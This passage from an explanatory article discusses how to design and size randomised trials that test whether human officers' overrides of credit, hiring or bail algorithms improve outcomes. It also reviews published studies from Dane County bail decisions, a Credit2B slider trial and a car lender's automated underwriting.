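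Fewer defaults per application aren't enough to show skill, though. If officers approve nobody the model rejected and randomly decline 500 of the 6,000 applicants it approved, the override arm has 330 defaults, 30 fewer than the model arm, but also 470 fewer repaid loans.

To compare the arms at equal acceptance, the lender can remove the lowest-scoring loans from the model arm until both arms have 5,500. If 50 of the 500 removed borrowers had defaulted, the model would have had 310 defaults at that cut-off, so the officers, with 330, would have done worse. This method resembles contraction, except that no lenient officer screened the model's borrowers first, so the result describes the model working alone.

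The lender can't do this if officers approve more people than the model, because the model arm has no outcomes for the extra applicants. It could avoid the problem by setting a more generous cut-off in the model arm and trimming afterwards, but it would have to make some loans that its usual rules would refuse.

### Keeping the loans the same in both arms

Suppose officers never change who gets a loan but reduce some credit limits, and this alone brings defaults down from 360 to 335. The trial produces the same figures as before. It still shows that giving officers more authority reduced defaults, but the conclusion that they turned away 25 more would-be defaulters is false. That conclusion assumes the number of would-be defaulters is the same in both arms, which is true only if both arms offer loans on the same terms.

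Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse a trial with a similar condition, which they call single-blinding. It holds if showing the judge a recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. It would fail if a judge told a defendant what the algorithm had recommended and the defendant behaved differently as a result. A lender can protect its trial by using the same rule in both arms to set the amount, interest rate and length of each loan, so that officers decide only whether to lend.

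Speed can also differ between arms. If the model decides in a minute and an officer takes three days, some good applicants in the override arm may borrow elsewhere before they get an answer. The lender would then see fewer repaid loans in that arm even if its officers had judged every applicant correctly. These lost loans are a cost of human review, but they result from delay rather than poor judgement, so the lender should record its offers as well as its loans.

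### Why 10,000 applications per arm is far too few

Even if the overrides really avoid 25 defaults per 10,000 applications, a trial of that size would probably miss the gain. The standard error of the difference is:

√(360 × 0.964 + 335 × 0.9665) ≈ 26 defaults

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 26 extra defaults to 76 fewer. If the lender repeated the trial many times, only about one in six repeats would give a statistically significant result.

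For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, the number of applications needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.036 × 0.964 + 0.0335 × 0.9665) / (0.036 − 0.0335)² ≈ 84,000

That makes 168,000 applications in total, about 11 times as many as the lender would need if it funded every rejection override. The reason is that officers and the model agree about nine applications in ten:

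| | Applications per 10,000 | Defaults, model arm | Defaults, override arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both would approve** | 5,500 | 275 | 275 |
| **Rejection overrides** | 500 | 85 | No loans |
| **Approval overrides** | 500 | No loans | 60 |
| **Both would decline** | 3,500 | No loans | No loans |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 360 | 335 |

All the information about the overrides is in the two middle rows. The 5,500 applicants in the top row get loans in either arm, so on average they add nothing to the difference. But each arm contains different people, and by chance one group might have 260 defaults and the other 290. These applicants account for about four-fifths of the chance variation in the trial. If officers overrode the model half as often, with the same skill, the difference would halve and the lender would need roughly four times as many applications.

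The lender can remove most of this noise if officers review every file and record a decision before the draw. It then knows which applications in the model arm the officers would have overridden, and can ignore the rest. It compares the 12% default rate of approval overrides in the override arm with the 17% rate of rejection overrides in the model arm. The comparison needs 774 loans of each kind, as calculated earlier, which takes about 15,500 applications per arm, or 31,000 in total.

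In effect, this version gives loans to randomly chosen applicants whom officers rejected by overriding the model, as in the earlier experiments with random acceptance. It shares their weakness, because officers who know that a computer will discard half their overrides may review files less carefully. The larger trial avoids this because its officers decide only on applications where their decision counts. The better choice depends mostly on how many applications the lender receives.

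#### Randomising officers or vacancies

A lender could randomise officers instead of applications, giving some of them the right to override for a year and withholding it from others. This would pick up slower effects, such as officers losing interest in files they can't influence. But applications handled by the same officer tend to turn out alike, so each adds less information. If each officer handles 1,000 applications and outcomes for the same officer have a correlation of 0.001, the lender needs about twice as many applications as it would if it randomised them individually.

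An employer usually has to randomise vacancies rather than candidates. If candidates for the same job were in different arms, a manager's choice in the override arm would take the job away from someone in the model arm. If each vacancy has a separate pool of candidates and every vacancy is filled, both arms have the same number of hires. Each failed hire the managers avoid then means one more successful hire, and the employer doesn't have to adjust for different acceptance rates.

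It is harder to keep the job the same for all new hires, since managers may give extra help to the people they hired by overriding the model. The employer could reduce this problem by having someone else supervise the new hires.

### A trial that showed judges the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided without it in the rest.

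In the 1,891 first-arrest cases analysed, seeing the recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge made mistakes about as often with it as without it, counting both releases that ended in misconduct and unnecessary cash bail.

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 draft, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in just under 25% when the judge had. On balance, the recommendation therefore changed the decision in around 50 of the 948 cases in which the judge saw it. Any effect on mistakes had to come from those few cases, much as only a minority of the lender's 84,000 applications per arm matter. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the estimates come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present them as an illustration of the method,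 not as the trial's final results.

The trial randomised whether a judge received the algorithm's advice. The judge could ignore the advice in one arm and never saw it in the other, so neither arm shows what happens when nobody may overrule the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their design suits settings where the law requires a human decision, and that researchers elsewhere could add an arm in which the algorithm decides. A lender would need that arm to study the effect of allowing overrides.

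The researchers could only put bounds on how the algorithm would have done alone, because outcomes were unknown for people whom the judge gave cash bail and the algorithm would have released. These people made up about 9% of the cases that the judge decided without the algorithm's recommendation. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. When the outcome was new violent crime, the algorithm would also have made more mistakes overall.

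The other bail study, by Angelova and colleagues, compared judges and an algorithm at the same release rate and found that most judges did worse, which seems to contradict this result. In Dane County, however, the judge deciding alone released 75% of people without cash bail, while the algorithm would have released only 64% of the same people. This stricter cut-off could explain at least some of the algorithm's extra unnecessary bail, and a more lenient one might have made the algorithm look better.

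The comparison between judge and algorithm also depends on how much weight each mistake gets. In the 2024 draft, the judge was clearly preferable on missed court dates only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For new violent crime, the judge was preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits such a crime. No weighting tested in the draft clearly favoured the algorithm.

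### A slider for adjusting credit lines

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial that comes closer to randomising overrides in lending. The 428 participants were trade creditors (suppliers that let their business customers pay later) who subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit line for each. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line. An email told them to use it if they had proprietary information about a customer.

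Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, where the extra reduction was about 18%. Costello and colleagues found no clear effect for private firms with accounts. They conclude that human discretion still helps with very opaque borrowers, and that for other firms the model already picks up much of what a lender would know.

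Results were worse for customers who had many suppliers competing to sell to them, although there is only weak evidence that the slider made them pay later. Total sales orders rose more among suppliers with the slider, so some suppliers may have knowingly lent to riskier customers to win business. A model trained to predict late payment would not account for this aim.

#### What the slider changed

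Suppliers without the slider also departed from the model's recommendations. Before the trial, both groups' actual lending differed from the recommended credit lines by about 50% on average. The slider increased this gap by about 18 percentage points, so the trial compares some discretion with more discretion and can't show how either group would have done under the model alone. Credit2B didn't record how suppliers moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts suppliers lent.

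The slider changes loan size, which the lender's trial has to keep the same. These loans carry no interest, so pricing didn't differ between the groups, but better payment could come from choosing better customers, giving existing customers more suitable amounts, or both. Costello and colleagues also couldn't observe how closely suppliers monitored their customers, though the seven suppliers who answered a follow-up email suggested that staffing and pay had stayed the same.

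The data don't record refusals either. In a robustness check, Costello and colleagues treated customers who disappeared from the records as refused by the supplier, although they may simply not have ordered anything. They found no significant change in total credit, but their estimate is consistent with anything from a 30% cut to a 32% increase, so it is too imprecise to show that the two groups were about equally generous.

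They also measured late payment as an average weighted by how much each supplier was lending to each customer in December, after the slider was introduced. The slider influenced these weights, so this measure is closer to counting per loan than per application. Suppliers with the slider had shifted their lending towards customers with lower credit scores. Some of those customers were probably having a temporary bad spell and would have paid more promptly in January whoever lent to them. This might explain part of the larger improvement.

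The trial covered half a million borrowers but randomised only 428 companies, and the result for private firms without social media rests on a small part of the data. Costello and colleagues chose their subgroups from earlier theory but did not register them in advance. A machine-learning search picked out similar firms, but it was designed to find where suppliers changed their lending most rather than where the changes worked best. The finding about these opaque borrowers is therefore promising but needs another trial.

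### Human and machine underwriting at a car lender

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes a trial at an American car lender, one of the ten largest in its market. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 alongside its human underwriters, and assigned each application at random to one or the other. The trial was big enough to detect small differences, with about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships leading to some 140,000 loans.

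The loans underwritten by the machine were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by humans and 6.8% less likely to default. Human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested, and machine-underwritten loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower. Most of the loans hadn't reached the end of their term, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of the profit, but the gaps were similar among the 19,000 or so loans whose full term fell within the study.

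These figures are per loan, and fewer than one application in ten became a loan. The percentages imply that about 23.5% of human-underwritten loans defaulted, compared with 21.9% of the machine's. If the machine had made 7% more loans than the humans from the same number of applications, both would have had the same number of defaults per application. If the humans had made 10% more loans of the same size, their total profit would have matched the machine's. To know whether the machine turned away more would-be defaulters, we need the number of loans in each arm as well as the default rates.

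The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, which raises profit even if both arms choose identical borrowers. The price also affects who borrows, because lenders bid against each other for each car buyer's loan. A human underwriter who offers a low rate wins more bids, including some for risky buyers whom other lenders wanted to charge more. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of differences in approvals, prices and bids won.

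Human underwriters seem to have had reasons to bid low. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for risky borrowers, and underwriters who wanted to win bids had an incentive to put those borrowers just below the limit. Loans just below the limit went to riskier people and had lower interest rates when a human, rather than the machine, had underwritten them. After three years, the default rate on these human-underwritten loans was eight percentage points higher than on the machine's. Better incentives might therefore have closed some of the gap without changing who or what made the decisions.

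The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and that humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. In the slider trial, human discretion helped most where borrowers were opaque. These findings are compatible because the people in the two studies had different information. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for ten years and know that its biggest client has just left. According to Jansen and colleagues' online appendix, the car lender's underwriters used guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, while the machine put the same sort of information into an equation. It isn't surprising that the equation did better where the data were complicated and the person knew little else.

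#### Why this isn't a test of overrides

The car lender's human underwriters assessed each application themselves, rather than starting from the machine's recommendation and deciding whether to change it. A person can be worse than a model at assessing all applicants and still be good at spotting the few the model gets wrong.

Suppose the lender in the running example added a third arm in which officers decide without seeing the model's recommendation, and that this arm approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants:

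| Who decides | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers alone** | 6,000 | 400 |
| **Model alone** | 6,000 | 360 |
| **Model, with officers' overrides** | 6,000 | 335 |

A trial with only the top two arms would show that the model avoids 40 defaults, and the lender might conclude that it should stop officers from overriding the model. It would then have 25 more defaults than if it had allowed overrides. Conversely, officers who do well on their own might override a good model too often, perhaps because they trust their own judgement on applications the model handles better. The car lender's trial is good evidence that replacing its underwriters with the machine made each loan more profitable, but it doesn't show whether those underwriters could have improved on the machine's decisions.
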